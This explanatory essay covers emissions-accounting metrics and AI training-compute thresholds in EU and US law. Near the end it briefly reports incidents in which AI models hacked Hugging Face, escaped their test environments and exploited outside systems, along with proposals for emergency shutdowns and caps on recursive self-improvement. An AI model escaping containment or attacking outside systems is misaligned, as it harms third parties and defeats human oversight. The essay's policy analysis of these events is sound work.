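In February 2026 EPA withdrew its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which also ended the off-cycle credits under them. The separate fuel economy standards still exist, though the administration relaxed them in September. Congress had already reduced the fine for missing them to zero in July 2025. Makers value fuel economy credits mainly because they avoid fines, so these credits are now worth little, even with a generous conversion factor.

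The European Commission, by contrast, proposed new super-credits in December 2025. Electric cars up to 4.2 metres long and made in the EU would each count as 1.3 cars until 2034. Suppose that in 2030 a maker has a target of 49.5 grams and 20 of every 100 cars it sells qualify. The EU would count 106 cars instead of 100, so the maker's true average could be as high as 52.5 grams.

The Commission wants to encourage small, affordable electric cars and support European factories. There is an environmental argument for rewarding small cars, because they need less material and electricity, which tailpipe figures do not count. The requirement to build them in the EU is mainly industrial policy, since an identical imported car emits the same amount on the road. The length limit would also create a notch. For a maker above its 2030 target, a European-built electric car 4.20 metres long would save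 about €1,400 more in fines than one of 4.21 metres. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it takes effect.

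## One number for many gases: how CO2-equivalence works

Climate targets usually cover several gases, which governments add up by converting each into the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect. The conversion factor is the gas's global warming potential (GWP). GWPs come from an outside scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whereas the petroleum-equivalency factor for electric cars came from an American government department, which inflated it as an incentive. Governments have relied on GWPs since the 1990s, despite repeated revisions, a gaming scandal and a long dispute over methane from cattle.

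### Adding up the warming

A greenhouse gas traps heat for as long as it stays in the air. Scientists express this as radiative forcing, the extra energy the planet retains, in watts per square metre. To calculate a GWP they sum the forcing from one kilogram of the gas over a chosen period of H years, and divide by the same sum for one kilogram of CO2:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt / ∫₀ᴴ F_CO2(t) dt

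Here F(t) is the forcing t years after the release. Despite its name, a GWP compares trapped energy and not temperature.

Methane traps far more heat per kilogram than CO2, but its lifetime is only about 12 years, so less than a fifth of a release is left after 20 years. Much of a CO2 release stays in the air for centuries. The table gives the sums from the IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (2021), in trillionths of a watt-year per square metre per kilogram.

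| Period | Methane | CO2 | GWP of methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

Methane causes about 80% of its 100-year warming in the first 20 years. After that, its total warming grows little while CO2's keeps rising, so methane's GWP falls as the time horizon lengthens.

### Choosing the period

Suppose a government can spend the same money on stopping a leak of one tonne of methane or on avoiding 50 tonnes of CO2. Over 20 years the methane counts as 81 tonnes of CO2, so stopping the leak is better, but over 100 years it counts as 28, so avoiding the CO2 is better. The right choice depends on how much weight the government gives to the next few decades compared with later ones, which physics cannot determine. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) said that nobody had determined the proper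 period scientifically, economically or politically.

Another measure, the global temperature-change potential, compares gases by how much warmer they make the planet at the end of the period, ignoring any warming before then. By that measure, a kilogram of methane counts as only about 5 kilograms of CO2 after 100 years. The IPCC suggests that an endpoint measure suits a goal of staying below a certain temperature at a certain date, while a measure that sums effects over the whole period suits a goal of limiting damage that builds up over time.

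Climate treaties use the 100-year GWP, but the governments that adopted it knew its weaknesses. According to *Common metrics*, a page from the UN climate convention's secretariat, the convention's scientific advisory body acknowledged that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that the 100-year period has limitations for short-lived gases. The body still considered GWPs well defined and useful.

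### How methane's value changed, and which value the law used

| IPCC report | Methane, 20 years | Methane, 100 years | Treaty accounts that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 | |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 | Kyoto Protocol, 2008 to 2012 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | Kyoto Protocol, 2013 to 2020 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | Paris Agreement |
| 2021 | 81.2 | 27.9 | |

The 100-year value has risen by a third since 1990, which is less than the latest estimate's uncertainty of about 11 in either direction.

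Some of the revisions reflect better knowledge of methane. Between 2013 and 2021, the IPCC raised its estimate of how much heat a given concentration of methane traps by 7%, but lowered its estimates of methane's lifetime and side effects on other gases. Other revisions come from changes elsewhere in the calculation. For example, methane's warming causes soils and oceans to release some CO2, and the 2013 report gave a second value of 34 that included this effect. The 2021 value also includes it, but the IPCC now thinks the effect is smaller. Methane's GWP can also change even if methane's own properties stay the same. As CO2 accumulates in the air, each additional kilogram of it traps slightly less heat, which raises the GWP of every other gas.

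The 2021 report also gives separate values for methane from different sources, because methane eventually turns into CO2. The carbon in methane from a gas well is new to the atmosphere, whereas a cow's methane contains carbon that grass recently took out of the air. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* lists 29.8 for leaks of fossil methane and 27.0 for biological methane. Methane that escapes unburned when someone burns fossil fuel also gets 27.0, since national accounts normally already count all the carbon in that fuel as CO2.

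Treaties deal with these revisions by keeping to one set of values. The Kyoto Protocol's first accounts used the 1995 values until the end of 2012, although the IPCC had published new ones in 2001 and 2007. The Paris Agreement's accounts use the 2013 values until governments agree to adopt later ones.

Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 2 million tonnes of methane in its base year, and later emits 90 million and 2.2 million. With a methane value of 21, its total falls from 142 to 136.2 million tonnes, a cut of 4.1%. If the country applied a new value of 28 only to the later year, its emissions would appear to have risen by 6.8%. Applying 28 to both years removes the apparent rise but shrinks the cut to 2.8%, so the country would miss a 4% target that it had met under the old value.

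Real margins can be as narrow. According to provisional official figures quoted in *Did Ireland meet Carbon Budget 1?* (Price, 2026), Ireland used 293.9 million of the 295 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in its carbon budget for 2021 to 2025. Ireland emits roughly 0.6 million tonnes of methane a year, so raising methane's GWP by one point would add about 3 million tonnes to the five-year total, nearly three times the margin.

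Countries also report each gas in tonnes, so anyone who prefers a newer value to the frozen one, or a 20-year period, can recalculate the total. According to slides from an IPCC workshop, the IPCC increasingly reports each gas separately where it can and gives CO2-equivalent only in addition.

### The waste gas that was worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the 1995 values, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they avoided. Industrialised countries could buy these credits, each of which allowed them to emit one more tonne. A factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned about 11,700 credits.

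Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of burning HFC-23 at less than €1 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. At the peak price, a factory could burn a tonne of HFC-23 for less than €11,700 and sell the credits for over €280,000. Even at €10 a credit, a factory that made 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant earned about €3,500 in credits per tonne of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant usually sold for.

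In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), the American legal scholar Michael Wara found that HFC-23 accounted for almost 30% of the credits on the market. He estimated that the HFC-23 credits would cost buyers €4.7 billion by 2012, while paying the factories directly to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million. The overpayment moved money from buyers to the factories and to the Chinese government, which took 65% of the revenue from its factories' HFC-23 credits. It did not in itself add to warming.

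The credits increased total emissions if they led factories to make more waste HFC-23. Burning an extra tonne leaves the atmosphere no better off than if the factory had never made it, but the buyer of the credits can emit another 11,700 tonnes of CO2.

To prevent this, the CDM's rules excluded new factories, limited how much refrigerant output could count, and gave no credit for waste above 3% of that output. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider used the projects' monitoring data to check whether the limits worked. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it, so they evidently could run with less waste.

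Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for industrialised countries, had weaker oversight. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised waste gas production to unprecedented levels.

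It is less clear how much the CDM's HFC-23 credits exaggerated the total benefit. Nineteen projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM issued, for what works out at roughly 46,000 tonnes of gas. Carbon Pulse describes a study from the research institute RFF which found that some factories had increased production in the years that set their baselines and so received too many credits. Others received too few, and these errors may have cancelled out. This makes the scheme's overall effect look better, but it does not contradict Schneider's evidence that factories made more waste when they could earn credits for it.

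The repairs did not change the GWP. In 2011 the CDM's board lowered the amount of waste HFC-23 that could earn credits from 3% of refrigerant output to 1%, which cut the maximum from 351 credits per tonne of refrigerant to 117. Existing projects moved to the new limit only when they renewed their registration. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. In 2016 governments agreed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that requires factories to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

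The GWP of 11,700 was, if anything, too low, since the IPCC now puts HFC-23's at 14,600. The fault lay in paying factories to destroy the gas at the market price of CO2, and in measuring the destruction from a baseline they could influence. The high conversion factor made that fault far more expensive, because each tonne of HFC-23 produced unnecessarily earned thousands of false credits.

### GWP*: counting changes in methane

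The argument over methane is about how to convert it to CO2-equivalent. If a country emits the same amount of CO2 every year, the gas accumulates and keeps warming the planet. If a herd of cattle emits the same amount of methane every year, the old methane breaks down about as fast as the herd adds more. The concentration levels off, and after a few decades the temperature rises only slowly. Conventional GWP converts both into a constant annual amount of CO2-equivalent, so it doesn't show this difference.

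Myles Allen and colleagues proposed an alternative called GWP* in 2018, and Michelle Cain and colleagues refined it in 2019. It treats a lasting rise in the rate of methane emissions like a single large release of CO2, because the two have similar effects on temperature. The refined version also counts a small part of the current emissions, to allow for the slow warming that continues when methane emissions are steady. With a 100-year GWP and a comparison over 20 years, it becomes

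CO2-equivalent = GWP × (4 × methane now − 3.75 × methane 20 years ago)

The table applies this to four countries, in millions of tonnes a year, with the biological value of 27.

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | CO2-equivalent, GWP | CO2-equivalent, GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 27 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 27 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 27 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 24 | −4 |

In an example from an IPCC workshop, a new source emits one tonne of methane every year. GWP* counts this as 108 tonnes of CO2 a year for the first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Over a century this adds up to 2,700 tonnes, the same as under the ordinary GWP, but most of it falls in the first 20 years, when the temperature is rising fastest.

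Under GWP*, methane emissions count as zero CO2-equivalent when they fall by about 6% over 20 years, or 0.3% a year. The IPCC, citing Cain and colleagues, gives the same rate of decline as roughly what keeps the warming from methane stable.

### The fairness objection

The second and third countries in the table emit the same amount of methane today, but GWP* assigns the second country about eight times as much CO2-equivalent because its emissions have grown. *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level* (Rogelj and Schleussner, 2019) argues that this would put most developing countries at a disadvantage. A rich country with a large, long-established herd would look almost harmless, while a poorer country building up its herd would look like a heavy polluter.

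*Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain et al., 2021) defends GWP* as a way to calculate how much warming a given series of emissions causes. It treats the fair division of effort as a separate decision and argues that governments can use GWP* to calculate a country's whole historical contribution as easily as its latest change. Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) rejected this defence in their reply to the comment.

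GWP* follows temperature better than ordinary GWP when a country's methane emissions are steady or falling. But it measures only the warming added to what the country already causes. A cattle herd of constant size keeps the planet warmer than it would be without the herd, and much of that warming would fade within decades if the emissions stopped. Using GWP* for national targets without a correction treats the existing warming as something the country is entitled to maintain.

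The change would also alter targets that governments have already agreed to, a problem Schleussner, Nauels and colleagues examine in *Inconsistencies when applying novel metrics for emissions accounting to the Paris agreement*. If the world reaches net-zero emissions measured with ordinary GWPs, the temperature should slowly fall, because some CO2 removal has to offset the remaining methane. Net zero measured with GWP* would only hold the temperature roughly steady.

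### Methane targets in New Zealand and Ireland

New Zealand's climate law of 2019 gave methane from livestock and waste its own target, a cut of 10% from 2017 levels by 2030 and of 24% to 47% by 2050. The target is measured in tonnes of methane, so it needs no conversion factor. In 2025 the government applied the reasoning behind GWP* to the size of the cut. It lowered the 2050 target to between 14% and 24%, on the principle that the country's methane should cause no warming beyond the 2017 level.

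The Climate Change Commission, the government's independent adviser, had recommended 35% to 47%. Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) calls the change a weakening of almost 50%, which is right for the upper end of the range. It also says that if the ten largest meat and dairy exporters adopted the same approach, 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go uncounted this decade. That figure is the difference between the results of two accounting methods, so it shows how much the choice of method matters but not which method is right.

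A cut of 0.3% a year from 2017 would total about 9% by 2050. The new target is somewhat stricter, partly because each tonne of methane traps more heat if other countries reduce theirs. The government and its critics therefore disagree more about whether New Zealand should also undo some of the warming it already causes than about the physics. In September 2026 the Opportunity party promised to return to the Commission's advice, according to Greenpeace's *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026).

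Xinhua's *New Zealand projected to miss 2050 net-zero climate target* (2026) reports official projections that methane emissions will fall by only 5% by 2030, half the legal target. That is still a fall of about 0.4% a year, so New Zealand could miss its target and say, with some justification, that its methane was adding almost no further warming.

Ireland's national carbon budgets include methane, measured in ordinary CO2-equivalent. But its Climate Change Advisory Council used a related idea, temperature neutrality, when it proposed budgets for 2031 to 2040. The aim is for Ireland's emissions to stop adding to global warming by 2050. Ireland could achieve that while still emitting more methane than a net-zero target under ordinary GWPs would allow. The difference matters a great deal for Ireland because its many cattle emit methane.

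### Why the 100-year GWP has lasted

The 100-year GWP remains the common unit even though almost everyone involved accepts that the choice of 100 years is arbitrary. One reason is that the IPCC, which publishes the values, sells no credits and has no emissions target to meet. Refrigerant factories and farming ministries don't supply the GWPs used to convert their emissions, whereas carmakers helped to determine their own baselines when Europe changed its CO2 test.

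The IPCC also publishes the equation and the inputs. A government that wants a lower value for methane has to say whether it disputes the gas's lifetime, the heat it traps or the choice of period. The first two are scientific questions that other researchers can check. The choice of period is political, and the published 20-year and 500-year values show how much it changes the result.

Revisions to the values have been small and several years apart, and governments decide when to adopt them in their accounts, which causes some delay. In 2012, governments still counted methane at 21 in their Kyoto accounts, five years after the IPCC had moved to 25. But the delay also meant that a country could plan its cuts around one set of values without a new scientific report changing its obligations halfway through.

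Habit also helps keep CO2-equivalence in use. Governments have set so many targets, budgets and carbon prices in this unit that replacing it would immediately make some countries look better and others worse. Those that looked worse would have good reason to resist, even if the new measure were scientifically better.

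## How AI laws count training compute, and how the 10^26 line has aged

AI laws add up the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, each of which is one addition or multiplication, and attach duties to models above a set total, usually 10^25 or 10^26. They count every operation equally, however much a developer gets out of it, whereas climate accounts give a tonne of methane more weight than a tonne of CO2.

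### Estimating the operations in a training run

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

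C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Taha Research Platform's *Scaling laws as governance clocks* puts GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 120 times as much.

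An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta reported that this model took 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they averaged 40% of that speed:

30.8 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25

The two estimates differ by about 16%, which matters only for a model close to a threshold.

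The formula needs more care with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25, while mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and put the model well above it.

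### What a counting rule has to settle

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which another model wrote.

Suppose a developer pretrains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which came from another model with 300 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best 10 trillion. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction.

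| What the rule counts | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best attempts | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Writing all the attempts | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The same model is below the European threshold under the narrowest counting rule and at more than twice the threshold under the broadest. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in its call for comments, covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". It does not mention synthetic data or say whether reinforcement learning compute includes attempts that the developer discards.

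Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is harder to deal with. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP teacher, but the student may have much of the teacher's ability. A rule that counts only the student's own training compute will miss such a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with this by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

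A rule must also say what happens when one firm modifies another firm's model. California's law covers a developer only if it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a huge open model takes on no duties. European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat the modifying firm as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original compute. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models and would have added a $10 million cost test, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

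### The thresholds and who can change them

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Further test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The provider can contest the classification | European Commission |
| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature |
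| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Legislature |

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same thresholds for the EU and the two states. The American order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws.

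The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing it.

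Only the Legislature can change California's threshold, just as only Congress can change the threshold for the gas guzzler tax. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

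### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data before training starts, so it already knows whether it will cross the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. Chips, electricity and rental contracts also leave records that an outsider can audit.

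Computing is expensive enough to keep small firms below the thresholds. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, though newer chips do the same work for less. Heim and Koessler argue that developers also have a reason not to evade a threshold by cutting their training compute, because doing so generally produces a weaker model.

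That last argument holds only while training methods stay the same. Better algorithms get more capability from the same training compute, roughly as turbochargers got more power from the same engine displacement. Developers want better algorithms whether or not a law exists.

California's expert group on frontier AI reached a similar view in June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought training compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. It was more wary of tests based on a company's size, which could miss important developers. A revenue test has this weakness because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything.

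### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is too loosely related to risk to support such rules. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, released the following year, scored higher on a standard set of tests. It had 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much compute.

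Developers can also make a finished model more capable with little or no further training, by connecting it to a search engine or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning uses a lot of compute, but the laws count only training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

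When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he made the related argument that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same basic threshold of 10^26. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if a threshold's suitability depends on its purpose. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would have required safety measures and made developers liable for serious harm.

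Hooker's examples are stronger evidence against using a compute threshold to determine which precautions a developer must take than against using one to select models for review. But they also show how a threshold used to select models could miss dangerous ones.

### Frontier models below the line

When the American executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25. No publicly known model had exceeded the threshold.

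Most forecasters then expected the line to catch too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. The law firm Orrick made the same point about SB 53 in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and saw the annual review as protection against this "scope creep".

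The opposite problem came to light in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so the figures are not low because they count only pretraining.

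"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded 10^26 but that several versions of the mid-sized Opus did not.

Many of Anthropic's models used considerably less compute than the 10^26 line, which suggests that the company didn't need more. If it had been holding models just under the line to avoid the law, as carmakers did with the steps of the gas guzzler tax, many of them should have totals slightly below 10^26. Anthropic also had little to gain from avoidance if it had already trained even one model above the line, because the law then continues to cover the developer as a company.

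The threshold still matters for such a company, because some duties apply model by model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. It encourages but does not require reports about incidents involving smaller models. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP caused such an incident, Anthropic would not have to tell the state, even though the model would be well above the European threshold.

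The 2025 forecasts may still prove right, because they concern a different quantity. Rising budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, so a legislature that wants to cover only the few leading models would raise it. Better algorithms also make the models below the threshold more capable, and a legislature that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger would lower it in response.

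SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But its findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also state that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the definition should move with the technology, so that relatively harmless models do not face unnecessary rules.

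A moving compute threshold might not solve the problem Kaplan disclosed. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far, which would include a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year. But if the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 again, and most of the year's Claude models would still fall below it.

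The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Outside researchers usually have to guess the number of parameters and tokens, since developers rarely publish them now. An auditor with access to a developer's records could estimate compute much more accurately, but SB 53 does not require such an audit.

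This also affects international agreements. backslashN points out that many proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, more clusters are big enough to train one, and inspectors would have to watch smaller sites. The inference is reasonable, though a developer also needs the algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

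### California's two reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department took comments until 1 June 2026. As of August, the state's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed nothing filed under this requirement.

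The law requires the department to consult academics, companies and others, and to follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These last criteria favour compute over capability tests, which are run later and leave more room for argument. The department can still recommend a different number.

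A separate review led to much broader proposals. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on independent verification, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

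The resulting report came out on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

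If "all AI companies" is meant literally, those baseline standards would not depend on the 10^26 line. The Legislature would still have to decide how far to apply expensive testing to small firms, so it would probably bring back some threshold. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

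### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold 100 times lower would impose rules meant for advanced AI on the developers of much weaker models. He also argued that large laboratories could easily absorb the cost of compliance while small firms could not, so the rules would protect companies like Anthropic from competition.

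Four days after Sacks spoke, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the first step of this argument. A model can evidently reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, so some of the best models may exceed a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten. The 10^27 figure may still be right for the largest training runs, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs.

The worry about small firms does not depend on that figure. A well-funded start-up could cross 10^25 with a single model for about $14 million of computing, and falling prices will let more firms do the same. The burden would depend on what the law requires. A short notification costs little, but annual audits and extensive testing could take a large share of a small firm's budget.

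Congress could spare small firms by combining the lower threshold with a revenue test like California's. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would then avoid the heaviest duties even if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the law would cover Anthropic's models. But a company with little revenue would also avoid those duties if its model were dangerous.

A federal threshold of 10^25 could also affect California. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with federal law where that serves the state law's purposes, so the department would have a strong reason to recommend the lower number. The Legislature would still have to approve it.

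## What it would take to adjust a compute trigger for efficiency

Since June 2026 Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But better algorithms will make the lower threshold out of date too. A legislature could instead adjust the threshold for efficiency every year, if it knew how fast efficiency was growing.

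### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor:

E = C × A

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, and A is the efficiency gain since a reference date. If developers now need a tenth of the operations they needed in 2023 for the same capability, A is 10, and a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^26.

To keep a threshold of 10^26 constant in these terms, a regulator has to divide it by A. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the threshold in raw compute after t years is 10^26 / gᵗ. The table shows that threshold after three years and the cost of that much compute at the earlier price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

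| Efficiency gain per year | A after three years | Raw line (FLOP) | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.2 million |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $650,000 |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $650 |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates of training efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Adjusting the trigger for three years of gains at the lowest and highest rates gives thresholds 8,000 times apart. A start-up could afford a training run at the higher threshold, and a student could afford one at the lower. Anthropic's suggested cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year since 2023, less than the lowest estimate.

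The calculation assumes that the law should keep covering any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 would have been. No publicly known model was that capable then, but many may be now. A legislature that wants to cover only the leading models would lower the threshold more slowly, or not at all.

### Why the estimates differ

Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who tested this design on small models would report a much smaller gain than one who tested it on the largest.

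The measured efficiency gain also depends on the compute budget used for the comparison. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain is 3.3-fold. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model on the old budget of 10^25. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Over three years, these rates compound to 37-fold and 16-fold, although both describe the same algorithms.

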